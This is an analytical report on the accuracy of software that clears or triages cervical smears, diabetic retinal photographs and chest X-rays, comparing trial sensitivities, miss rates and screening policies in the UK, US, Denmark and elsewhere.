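In 2010 the FDA told laboratories to count a slide as half if the reader saw only the selected fields and as one and a half if she also searched the whole slide, with a daily limit of 100. It warned that exceeding this limit put the detection of cancers and precancers at risk. But if 15% of slides need a full search, the formula still allows about 154 slides a day. It also gives a cytotechnologist under pressure a reason not to mark anything, because marking a suspicious field leads to a full search, which triples the slide's count.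 The task force recommended an average of no more than 70 a day on the FDA's count, or about 108 actual slides if 15% need a full search. It also recommended fully searching at least 15% of slides.

Two small experiments suggest that cytotechnologists report fewer abnormal slides when they work faster. Elsheikh and colleagues asked three cytotechnologists using ThinPrep to speed up in stages over eight weeks. They went from 87 slides a day to 118, and the share they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. In a second laboratory, three people using a competing machine went from 77 slides a day to 114, and their abnormal rate fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

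Most of the drop in the ThinPrep experiment was in "atypical" slides, the mildest category. The share of these that tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%. Elsheikh takes this as a sign that the faster readers were under-reporting real abnormalities, and they do seem to have applied a stricter criterion. But if the laboratory tested nearly all the atypical slides, those with the virus fell only from about 3.2 to 2.9 per 100 slides, while those without it fell from 3.5 to 2.0, so most of what the readers stopped reporting was probably harmless. Elsheikh also cites evidence that detection of high-grade abnormalities can fall when readers screen more than 100 slides a day, which is a stronger reason for concern.

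### The Manchester trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared the two kinds of filtering against biopsy results, which neither US trial did. It used 72,837 samples from women in Greater Manchester and two machines, ThinPrep and FocalPoint (the later name for AutoPap). By then FocalPoint could also guide a reader to selected fields, ten per slide according to Elsheikh.

The researchers randomly assigned a third of the samples to manual reading alone and the rest to both manual and automation-assisted reading. Readers did not know which samples would get both. Doctors acted on the worse of the two results, so, as in Córdoba, no woman's care depended on the machine alone. The main measure was how many cases of CIN2+ (moderate or worse precancerous change) each method found. Doctors in the trial treated women with CIN2+.

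Assisted reading found 8% fewer of these cases than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). Sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower, which implies roughly 72% with assisted reading and 79% with manual reading. Specificity was very slightly higher. Readers got through 60 to 80% more slides a day, but the equipment cost so much that the cost per case found was almost the same, £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without. Readers also found assisted reading more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing it.

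Doctors found CIN2+ in 1.5% of the women whose slides had both readings, against 1.6% of those whose slides had only a manual reading. The difference could be due to chance, but a useful second reading should have raised the detection rate, so this result is another reason for doubt.

The results for cleared slides were much better. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review, and these included 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases found. That is around 11 cases if about half of the doubly read slides went through FocalPoint. The trial also included a small number of samples from clinics that investigate abnormal smears. Kitchener and colleagues calculate that the share of cases in cleared slides would have been under 1% with routine screening samples alone.

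That difference supports the FDA's 1998 rule against using the machine on high-risk slides. It may also make the software look slightly better than it is because, as in Córdoba, the trial could not count lesions that both the software and the readers missed in routine screening. Women at the clinics were being investigated anyway, so doctors could find a lesion whatever the slide showed.

### Why clearing lost less than assisted reading

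Productivity gains of 60 to 80% mean that each slide took 38 to 44% less time. If cleared slides take as long to read as others, the two kinds of filtering compare like this:

| | Reading time saved | CIN2+ cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields on every slide | 38–44% | 8% |
| Clearing, all samples | 22% | 3.1% |
| Clearing, routine samples only | About a fifth | Under 1% |

Clearing slides is the easier job for software. It only has to decide whether a slide belongs among the least suspicious fifth, and a diseased slide usually has many abnormal cells. The software can misjudge most of them and still rank the slide high enough for a person to read it. Even the cancer slides that Cytyc described as having few cancer cells had between 5 and 20.

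Assisted reading shows the person less of every slide, including the diseased ones. Kitchener and colleagues found that in most missed cases the displayed fields contained abnormal cells that the readers had failed to recognise. Elsheikh reports the same pattern in other studies. The software may still have contributed to these misses, because a reader who searches a whole slide gets more chances to notice something.

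Suppose a slide has ten abnormal fields, and a reader has a 20% chance of recognising each one. If she searches the whole slide, her chance of noticing at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the software shows her five of the ten, it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Reviewers of the missed slides would then find abnormal cells among the displayed fields every time and attribute the misses to the reader. To match a full search, the reader would need a 36% chance of recognising each of the five fields, much higher than for an average field. A reader who dismisses one odd-looking cell will probably dismiss others like it, so real fields are not independent and the true loss should be smaller.

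Other things probably contributed. A reader who assumes the machine has picked out the worst cells may be reassured by an unremarkable set, as people were by unmarked images in Kunar's experiments. She also sees less of the normal background for comparison. The trial cannot separate these causes.

Kitchener and colleagues thought the clearing function deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time, but the economic case was modest. Across all the samples, reading slides manually instead of clearing them would have cost about £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ found, less than the £2,838 per case for manual screening. A service therefore could not count on finding more disease by spending the savings elsewhere. Limiting clearing to routine samples would improve the trade-off because fewer cases would be missed.

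### What HPV testing changed

In 2011, FocalPoint's British supplier promoted the system's clearing function as compatible with the HPV testing that the UK programme was about to introduce, according to Labmedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. HPV testing later replaced much of that function. One such test may be used as the first step in screening from the age of 25, according to an FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST, 240 TESTS; COBAS HPV TEST, 960 TESTS*. England also now tests for the virus first, and laboratories examine cells only from women who have it.

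The virus test clears most women before anyone makes a slide. The remaining slides come from women at raised risk, a group similar to the one the FDA had excluded from AutoPap. Software therefore has far fewer slides to clear, and clearing them is riskier. BEUDAMED's *P950009 S020* records that BD, which had taken over the product, still held the US licence in April 2016, when the FDA approved a manufacturing site for it.

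Assisted reading did better commercially, despite the Manchester result. Elsheikh estimated in 2012 that US laboratories used it for 50 to 65% of more than 55 million smears a year. US women aged 30 to 65 can still choose screening by cell examination alone every three years, according to Aetna's *Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*.

### Digital slides with a person on every case

Hologic, which now sells the ThinPrep system, has a newer system called Genius. It photographs the whole slide, and a neural network picks out the cells that matter most for diagnosis. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a gallery of 30 main images, with up to 30 more on request, beside a zoomable picture of the whole slide. The reader must review the entire gallery for every slide and check the glass slide if in doubt. The labelling the FDA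 posts for the ThinPrep Integrated Imager also requires a person to view the selected fields on every slide.

The FDA's evaluation includes a study of 1,994 slides at four laboratories. Three teams at each laboratory read that laboratory's slides manually, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System, then with Genius, at least two weeks apart. For high-grade abnormalities or cancer, the results were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
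|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reading | 74.0% | 97.2% | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| ThinPrep Imaging System | 77.9% | 96.6% | 2.6 | +0.5 |
| Genius | 81.5% | 94.8% | 2.5 | +0.4 |

The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show that discriminability barely changed. Readers using the software caught more disease because they were more willing to call slides abnormal. A gallery of a slide's oddest cells may look worse than the whole slide, even when the woman is healthy.

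In Manchester, readers using software had called fewer slides abnormal. The mix of slides may explain the difference. Nearly half of the Genius study's slides were abnormal, compared with about one in 20 in Manchester, and people are more willing to report a target when targets are common. The gain also varied between laboratories, from 29 percentage points better than manual reading to 10 points worse. In ordinary screening, where abnormal slides are rare, readers might be slower to act on what the gallery shows them.

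## Diabetic eye screening: clearing patients by software

HPV testing left cervical laboratories with few slides for software to clear, but software still clears patients in diabetic eye screening. Scotland's national programme has used it this way since 2012, and human graders look only at the photographs of the remaining patients.

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called retinopathy. Its first signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that seldom affect sight. As retinopathy gets worse, vessels bleed and become blocked. In the last stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow that can bleed and detach the retina. Damage near the centre of the retina, called maculopathy, blurs central vision. Treatment works best before the patient notices any symptoms, so the UK invites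 people with diabetes aged 12 or over to have their retinas photographed every one or two years.

### One grader for most healthy eyes

The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), describes how England grades the photographs. A first grader looks at every patient's set. If the first grader finds disease, a second grader looks too, and a third settles disagreements. Sets that show proliferative disease or are too poor to grade go straight to a senior grader, who decides on referral. If the first grader finds no disease, the patient is invited back in a year or two, although a second grader checks a random 10% of these sets.

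Nine in ten people whose photographs look normal therefore already depend on one person's judgement. Software that takes over the first step removes one human reading for each patient it clears, but in Córdoba it would remove two.

### Scotland's autograder

The Scottish software first checks that the photographs show the right part of each retina and are sharp enough for the small vessels to be visible. It then searches for dark dots that could be microaneurysms or small haemorrhages. If it finds any, or if a photograph is poor, all of the patient's photographs go to a human grader. The software does not judge how severe the disease is.

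*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) tested the software before the national programme adopted it, using photographs of 33,535 consecutive patients from Glasgow and Fife that staff had already graded. The software would have cleared 12,185 of the patients, or 36.3%.

| Grade | Patients | Cleared by software |
|---|---|---|
| No visible retinopathy | 21,503 | 10,835 (50%) |
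| Mild retinopathy | 7,964 | 1,286 (16%) |
| Maculopathy needing a repeat in 6 months | 387 | 3 (0.8%) |
| Maculopathy needing referral | 1,130 | 31 (2.7%) |
| Worse than mild retinopathy, including proliferative | 697 | 0 |
| Photographs too poor to grade | 1,827 | 3 (0.2%) |

The software cleared 36% of all patients and 0.9% (37 of 4,041) of those who needed more than a routine invitation the next year. In Córdoba, software cleared 64% of the examinations and 4% of the known cancers.

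The figure of 37 depends on the judgment of seven senior ophthalmologists, who reviewed the 127 patients whom the software had cleared but for whom staff had originally wanted prompt action. They sided with the software in 63 cases and with the staff in 37. They were split on the other 27, which the table leaves out. Counting all 27 as misses would raise the rate to 1.6%. Nobody reviewed the patients whom both the software and the staff had passed as healthy, so the audit could not count disease that both had missed.

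All 31 missed referrals had maculopathy. Fleming and colleagues think these patients had clearly visible fatty deposits near the centre of the retina but no obvious dots, and the software searches only for dots. Few would have needed treatment at once. In another Scottish study, only 13% of patients with similar signs received laser treatment, which would be about four of the 31.

The share of patients cleared has since risen a little. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* reports a share of about 40%, while *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software* reports that half of the images graded in 2018 needed no human review. Local equipment also affects the share. Eight of the ten cameras in the audit left specks on the images that resembled microaneurysms, which may be why the software cleared fewer patients in the audit than in an earlier study in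 Grampian (46%).

Graders never see the patients the software clears, so routine grading reveals its false alarms but not its misses. Finding the misses requires a separate check, such as England's practice of having second graders look at a random 10% of normal image sets.

Evidence on how the software compares with human graders is mixed. In Grampian, the software detected 90.5% of patients with any retinopathy, compared with 86.5% for human graders. For disease worse than mild, the software detected 97.9% and human graders 99.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. (*Target Product Profile* gives 90.5% as the sensitivity for referable disease, but that figure appears to be for any retinopathy.) The 2026 review, however, relies on a 2024 study in which the software was less sensitive than human graders to any retinopathy.

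### An autonomous test in US clinics

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, for use in primary care. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether there is "more than mild" retinopathy. No doctor reviews the images first. Patients who test positive need to see an eye specialist, and those who test negative should return in a year. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. AutoPap had been closing cases without human review for two decades by then, but it could only clear slides, whereas IDx-DR also reports disease.

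*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the trial that supported the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The reference standard was stricter than in the British studies. Certified photographers took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and scans of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. By that standard, 198 people (23.8%) had more than mild disease.

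Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the trial's preset minimums of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the minimum. The software produced a result for 96.1% of participants. The other 4% still needed to be examined some other way, and an ungradable image is a safe failure as long as the clinic arranges that examination.

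At these rates, the software would have given a negative result to about 600 people in the trial, around 25 of whom (one in 24) had more than mild disease. Among the patients cleared in the Scottish audit, the figure was about one in 330. Much of the difference may come from the trial's better reference images, which can reveal disease that ordinary photographs miss, and from its higher prevalence of disease.

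Measured sensitivity also depends on the grading rules. In a Dutch study summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the sensitivity of IDx-DR was 91% when three specialists used one grading system and 68% when they used another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports a sensitivity of 95.9% but a specificity of only 68.5%.

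The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the software's results and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. Many of those clinics' patients might otherwise get no eye examination, because specialists are scarce and doctors do not always refer. For them, a test that misses one case in eight can still be a large improvement, but it would be worse than the existing service where a trained grader already looks at every photograph.

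### Eight programs on the same London photographs

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial products on one population. The researchers invited 25 manufacturers, and eight submitted software to a secure server, where it processed 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. The manufacturers never saw the human grades.

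The reference standard was the final human grade. Of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, 24,479 showed referable disease. About three-quarters of these were the mildest kind, maculopathy with only mild retinopathy.

| Program | Visits cleared | Sensitivity: mild retinopathy with maculopathy | Sensitivity: moderate to severe retinopathy | Sensitivity: proliferative retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
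| NEC | 27% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 35% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| DRISTi | 50% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| EyeArt | 52% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| OphtAI | 66% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Retmarker | 67% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Remidio | 72% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| MONA | 77% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

EyeArt stands out because it cleared half of the visits and still caught nearly all the disease at every grade. It missed about 12 of the 1,978 visits with proliferative retinopathy, while OphtAI missed about 83.

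Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight programs did at least as well as first graders on the two more severe grades, but this depends on how they score the graders. First graders classed 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and every program matched that. But a first grader sends a set on if she sees any disease, even if she underrates it. First graders sent on 98.4% of proliferative cases and 99.4% of moderate to severe ones, and only EyeArt and NEC matched both figures.

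The comparison also favours the human graders. When a first grader misses disease, the final grade is usually "no disease", because only a tenth of the sets graded normal are checked again. Some of the software's apparent false alarms may have been disease that the graders missed.

Sensitivity to the two more severe grades typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between ethnic groups. Some gaps were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi detected 91.0% of it in White patients, 86.4% in South Asian patients and 83.9% in Black patients. EyeArt detected 97.8%, 98.3% and 98.5%, respectively, but among patients without referable disease, it wrongly flagged 36% of White patients and 48% of Black patients. In a filter, these false alarms create extra work for graders but little risk to patients.

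MONA's detection rate varied more with age than with ethnicity. It detected 90% of referable disease in people under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over. Human first-level graders also did worse with older patients, whose cataracts and small pupils make the photographs less clear.

The misses included few emergencies. Among 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each program cleared between 5 and 24 who needed urgent referral and between 6 and 56 others who needed an ophthalmologist. (The paper describes all 18,887 as cases that the software missed, which cannot be right, because even the least sensitive program missed only about 4,000.)

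### Replacing the first grader or working ahead of her

Software could replace the first grader or clear patients before the first grader starts. A rough calculation from the London figures for EyeArt shows that these two arrangements change the graders' lists in opposite ways. It assumes that first graders agree with the final grades and that a person checks 10% of the cleared sets.

| | Sets to read | Share with referable disease |
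|---|---|---|
| First graders now | 201,000 | 12% |
| First graders with software ahead of them | 108,000 | 22% |
| Second-stage graders now | 83,000 | 30% |
| Second-stage graders with software in place of the first grader | 108,000 | 22% |

If the software screens patients before the first graders do, it nearly halves the number of image sets they read and raises the proportion that show disease. If it replaces the first graders, it eliminates all 201,000 first readings, but the more experienced second-stage graders would have 30% more sets to read, and more of those sets would be normal. With NEC's program, which clears fewer patients, they would have 85% more. Prevalence would still be far above the levels at which Wolfe's volunteers missed most, so the extra work is probably a bigger problem than the low-prevalence effect.

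The UK National Screening Committee, which advises all four UK governments, concluded in 2021 that automated grading needed more research, according to its *Automated grading in diabetic eye screening*. In 2024 it received a proposal to replace England's first graders with software. The 2026 review judged three of the eight London programs (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC) about as sensitive as people, but all less specific. It found no recent UK study of cost-effectiveness and no study that followed patients through the whole screening process with software in the first grader's place. It also found no good evidence on how second graders respond to software referrals.

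The review recommended a trial within the working service, with software in either position. In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading, according to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). It opened a consultation on the new evidence, to run until 3 August, and said it would consider the responses before updating its position. Scotland, meanwhile, has used its older software for more than a decade.

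The review suggests that a trial could temporarily check more than 10% of the cleared patients. That seems wise, because a 10% sample would find, on average, only about one of EyeArt's 12 missed proliferative cases in two years.

### A repeat test as a safety net

Clearing patients is easier in diabetic eye screening than in most medical imaging because the software has only one disease to exclude, and that disease usually starts with small, countable signs. A normal chest X-ray report has to exclude many diseases. Retinopathy is also graded by severity, and software mostly misses the lower grades. In the Scottish audit, the software cleared 1,350 patients who had some abnormality, a disputed grade or poor photographs. Of these, 1,286 had only mild retinopathy and would have waited a year for their next photographs even if a person had graded them correctly.

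The repeat test can then catch what the first one missed, mainly because the disease progresses and becomes easier to detect. Running the same program again on an unchanged eye may produce the same mistake, as with a breast tumour that always gets a low score. Repeat testing is therefore less reliable for the missed maculopathy, since the Scottish software could fail to detect fatty deposits without dots year after year.

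Missing maculopathy matters less than it used to. Under the Scottish rules in *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025), many patients with deposits close to the centre of the retina now return in 6 or 12 months if their vision is good, whereas in the audit the same finding meant referral. For some of these patients, a miss now causes no delay.

Longer intervals between tests delay the next chance to catch missed disease. Scotland now invites people back after 24 months instead of 12 if two successive screens show no disease. People with mild retinopathy should return every year, but they move to the two-year schedule if the software wrongly clears them twice in a row. In the audit, it cleared 16% of mild cases. About 2.6% of people with mild retinopathy would be cleared twice in a row if its errors were independent from year to year, and 16% if it always missed the same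 people. Human graders also miss mild disease, so longer intervals carry this risk even without software.

England has also moved to two-year screening for people at low risk. Diabetes UK says this applies after two tests with no signs of retinopathy, whereas the 2026 review includes people with mild retinopathy. If the review is right, missing mild retinopathy in England does not change the screening interval, but a patient whose referable disease is missed may wait two years for the next screening instead of one.

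Repeat screening also protects only those who come back. In 2020/21, when the pandemic probably kept many people away, 67.9% of those invited in England attended. A programme that clears patients by software has good reason to follow up with people who miss their next appointment.

### Eye diseases the software does not look for

Scottish graders also record signs of other eye diseases, including age-related macular degeneration, blocked retinal veins, pigmented spots and a "cupped" optic disc, which can indicate glaucoma. Some of these signs lead to a referral. In England, if the first grader notices another eye disease, the case goes to the senior grader.

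The Scottish software was designed to find dots and poor photographs. It would probably flag a blocked vein, which causes bleeding, but it could easily miss a pigmented spot or a cupped disc in an otherwise clear photograph. The accuracy figures for both the Scottish and the London programs exclude such findings, so the harm from clearing these patients is unknown. Finding other diseases is a side benefit of a programme meant for diabetic eye disease, but patients may reasonably assume that a clear result means healthy eyes.

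The next screening test is a poor safeguard here, since wet macular degeneration can destroy central vision within months. Checking eyesight at the same visit helps somewhat. When Rudnicka and colleagues also sent every patient with vision of 6/12 or worse to a human grader, more of the maculopathy was caught, and the share of visits needing a grader rose from 23–74% to 35–77%. The same rule would send people whose sight had already deteriorated from other diseases to a grader, but not someone with early glaucoma or a suspicious pigmented spot who still sees well.

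## Chest X-rays: normal reports issued without a radiologist

Chest X-rays are harder to identify as normal than photographs of the retina. Each one shows the lungs, heart, large blood vessels and ribs, and patients have them for reasons ranging from a job application to a suspected tumour. A program has to exclude dozens of conditions before it reports an X-ray as normal.

Hospitals are interested anyway because they take so many chest X-rays. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put chest X-rays at about 40% of all diagnostic imaging and estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the alternative to a software report is a late reading by a radiologist.

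### How ChestLink decides

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in March 2022 as the first program that could issue final chest X-ray reports on its own. Oxipit has since been bought by Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company that now sells the product (Sectra, 2026). According to Sectra's listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the program looks for 75 kinds of finding on X-rays of adults. If it rates the chance of any abnormality as low enough, it reports the X-ray as normal. Otherwise it marks the suspected findings and sends the X-ray to a radiologist.

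ChestLink issues reports by itself only for films that any radiologist would call normal. Its maker, Oxipit, does not let it report disease because, the company says, radiologists often disagree about abnormal films and consider the patient's history, which the program does not see. Radiologists find nothing wrong in most of the cases ChestLink sends them.

Oxipit recommends introducing the program in stages. A hospital first runs it on old films to see how many it would clear, then uses it to draft reports that staff check, and only then uses it to issue final reports.

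### What counts as normal

Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. A film that would be normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease could be alarming in a healthy young adult. After an operation, a radiologist has to separate the changes that surgery always leaves from those that need urgent treatment.

The number of films software can clear depends on how "normal" is defined. In one study of Danish hospital patients, a film was normal only if it showed no abnormality, not even an old scar or a harmless variation in anatomy, and 28% of films qualified. A later study by the same group required only that a film show nothing remarkable, and 37% qualified.

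The number of possible findings is a further obstacle. Suppose a program checks for 75 findings separately and wrongly suspects each one in 1.5% of healthy people. If those errors were independent, the share of healthy films that passed every check would be

0.985⁷⁵ ≈ 32%

In practice, false alarms for different findings overlap on the same films, so more healthy films would pass than estimated here. Even so, a program that is rarely wrong about any single finding can fail to clear most healthy people.

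A patient with a normal X-ray may also still be ill. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Unlike a program that sees only the image, a radiologist who has read the request can recommend that scan in the report.

### Where software reports alone

The closest examples of routine use come from occupational health checks in Lithuania, where most of the people examined are healthy. Oxipit's press release *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks* (2022) describes a clinic that examines people for jobs, driving certificates and foreign travel. Those with a clear film could go home at once instead of waiting for a report. Oxipit said ChestLink could report 26% of the polyclinic's chest X-rays, or 40% of the healthy ones.

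At Šeškinės, another Lithuanian polyclinic, the program clears about 80% of the films from such checks, according to Oxipit. Reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, but the examining doctor acts on the program's result immediately, so the patient can leave before the radiologist signs.

Elsewhere, a person checks reports before they are issued. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tried ChestLink on about 20,000 chest X-rays and found that it could report 15 to 20% of them. Oxipit says the hospital has not moved to fully autonomous reporting because a physician must validate each result. AuntMinnieEurope writes that a hospital in Cyprus chose the version that only drafts reports. UK radiation law requires a human to sign the report.

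In the US, Aidoc, which makes the lung-clot software used in Chicago, is developing a program that drafts chest X-ray reports and leaves final approval to a clinician (Aidoc, 2026). Sectra markets the fully autonomous version of ChestLink, but in the published accounts of hospitals that use it, a radiologist either checks the result first or signs it later.

At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Warren Gefter argued that AI is not yet accurate or reliable enough to read chest X-rays alone, and 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll agreed (RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*). His opponent, Saurabh Jha, argued that interpreting chest X-rays requires no medical degree because doctors no longer use them for diagnosis. But chest X-rays still influence who gets a CT scan and how soon, as the late diagnoses after missed cancers in the LungIMPACT trial suggest.

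### The Danish studies

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of ChestLink, which AuntMinnie identifies as the product studied. It used consecutive chest X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. Three chest radiologists classified the X-rays without relying on the original reports. They found an abnormality on 1,100, including 617 with a critical one, and judged 429 completely normal.

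| | Films | Cleared by ChestLink | Passed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical abnormality | 617 | 1 | 616 |
| Other abnormality | 483 | 9 | 474 |
| Normal | 429 | 120 | 309 |
| All | 1,529 | 130 | 1,399 |

The program's sensitivity was 99.1%, and it cleared 28% of the normal films. Normal films were also only 28% of the total, so the 120 it correctly cleared made up 7.8% of all films. A hospital with similar patients would save its radiologists about one reading in twelve.

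The original radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones, compared with the program's 99.1% and 99.8%. Part of the gap for any abnormality is artificial, because radiologists often leave harmless changes out of a report. The comparison also favours the program because it passed nearly all the films to radiologists. A random selection of 1,399 films, the number it passed on, would have included about 91% of the critical ones.

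A fairer test is how many misses the program would add to those radiologists already make. Radiologists had missed 39 of 597 critical abnormalities in the films they reported. Letting the program clear films would have added at most one more, and none if the radiologist had overlooked it too. This favours the program, but one critical miss among 130 cleared films gives a very imprecise estimate, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

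The researchers in the later study looked for a better trade-off. They adapted a commercial program for a use it wasn't approved for, according to RSNA's summary, *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. The program gave a probability for each of 85 remarkable findings. The vendor put these on a common scale, and the highest became the film's overall score. The researchers could then move a single threshold and see how many films the program cleared at each level of sensitivity.

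The test included 1,961 patients with a median age of 72. At sensitivities of 98% or more, the program correctly cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the 730 unremarkable films. At the loosest setting, it correctly cleared about 20% of all films, more than twice the share in the 2023 study. The program, the definition of a clearable film and the threshold all differed between the two studies, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

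One of the radiologists also graded the missed findings without knowing whether the program or the original report had missed them. The program missed fewer critical findings than the reports did, but its misses were more severe on average. Louis Plesner thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's situation, and concludes that a program reporting alone must be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the same standard of care.

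The case of a 67-year-old woman in the study shows the risk of loosening the threshold. Her tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan. When set to 99% sensitivity, the program passed her X-ray on to a radiologist, but at 98% it cleared the X-ray as normal.

### One miss in 2,000 films, or one in 400

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested another product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The trial was silent, meaning the software processed films as they arrived but its results didn't affect anyone's care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 films (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97%, and it cleared 35% of the normal films.

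The reference standard was radiologists' written reports, which a language program sorted into normal and abnormal. About 6% of the films that Annalise had classified as normal, or roughly 750, had reports in the abnormal group. Experts reviewed these disagreements and found that the language program had mislabelled 412 of the reports. That would leave around 340 real disagreements, and the experts judged 31 of these to be clinically significant misses.

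Storey and colleagues estimate the rate of significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 films. But Annalise would have reported only 12,422 of those films without a radiologist. Among these, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400 instead of one in 2,000.

The 0.05% is a share of all films, including 50,661 that a radiologist would still have read. Counting those films lowers the rate without making any cleared patient safer. A program that cleared only 1% of films and missed a significant finding in one in 50 of those would have a rate of 0.02% across all films, less than half of Annalise's. But a patient it cleared would be eight times as likely to have a missed finding as one cleared by Annalise.

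The miss rate across all films can also make a program look worse than it is. If a better version of Annalise cleared 40% of films and still missed one in 400 of those, each cleared patient would face the same risk as before, but the rate across all films would double to 0.10%. A hospital can use the rate across all films to estimate how many misses to expect in a year, but a patient who gets a normal report from software needs the rate among cleared films, which is 0.25%.

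In a similar comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 UK reports, the program cleared 9,821 films, about 12%. The reports described an abnormality in 426 of these, and 15 of the disagreements were clinically significant, or 0.15% of the cleared films (AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*). Annalise's rate was higher, at 0.25%, but the two studies had different patients and probably judged clinical significance differently.

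Radiologists miss findings as well. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 films from a general hospital and a cancer centre with their reports. The software found 5,289 discrepancies, and an outside radiologist confirmed 47 clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out. That is 0.19% of the films, close to Annalise's 0.25% miss rate on the films it would have reported alone. But the films Annalise cleared should have contained far fewer findings to miss. A fair comparison would count the significant findings that radiologists miss in the same 12,422 films.

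The outside radiologist checked all 5,289 discrepancies in less than five hours, because most were obviously false. Clearing films could free far more time. At the three to four minutes per film that Leiden reports, reading the 12,422 films would take 600 to 800 hours, though plainly normal ones are surely quicker. If a hospital used a small part of the time saved to check discrepancies, it might catch more findings than the 31 it had lost by clearing films. But it could also set aside five hours for those checks without clearing any films.

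### What the reports could not reveal

The 31 misses are a minimum. Experts looked only at films where the software and the report disagreed, so they never saw the 18.5% of films, about 11,700, that both had called normal. Anything that the software and the radiologist both overlooked counted as agreement. Nobody checked the film, either, if the software missed a small tumour and the language program mistook the radiologist's report of it for a normal one.

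In LungIMPACT, the software called the X-rays of 55 people with lung cancer normal. Comparing its results with the reports alone would have found only 22 of these cases, because the reporter had agreed with the software about the other 33. The trial used a different program, and some of those tumours were probably invisible on the X-ray, so such a comparison could miss a smaller share of other findings.

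Plesner and colleagues could detect some shared mistakes because three specialists looked at every film again. A study of Finnish primary care patients also used a fresh reading. Oxipit reports that 4,451 of the study's 9,579 films were normal according to the original reports, and 4,644 after a consensus reading. ChestLink's sensitivity in that study was 99.8%, and it cleared 36.4% of the normal films. But a better reading can reveal only what is visible on the film, so it could miss a small tumour hidden behind the heart that would show up on a CT scan or when the patient became ill.

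### Moscow, the Emirates and India

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays, including the largest ones. Three of the studies had more than half a million films each. One covered preventive examinations in Moscow, one covered migrants at visa centres in the United Arab Emirates, and one used films from many sites in India's healthcare system.

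| | Moscow | United Arab Emirates | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 575,549 | 1,309,443 | 1,012,851 |
| Share of films with an abnormality | 45% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Share of films cleared | 54.8% | 71.5% | 99.8% |
| Abnormal films cleared | 290 | 749 | 1,011 |
| Sensitivity | 99.9% | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Abnormal films per 1,000 cleared | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

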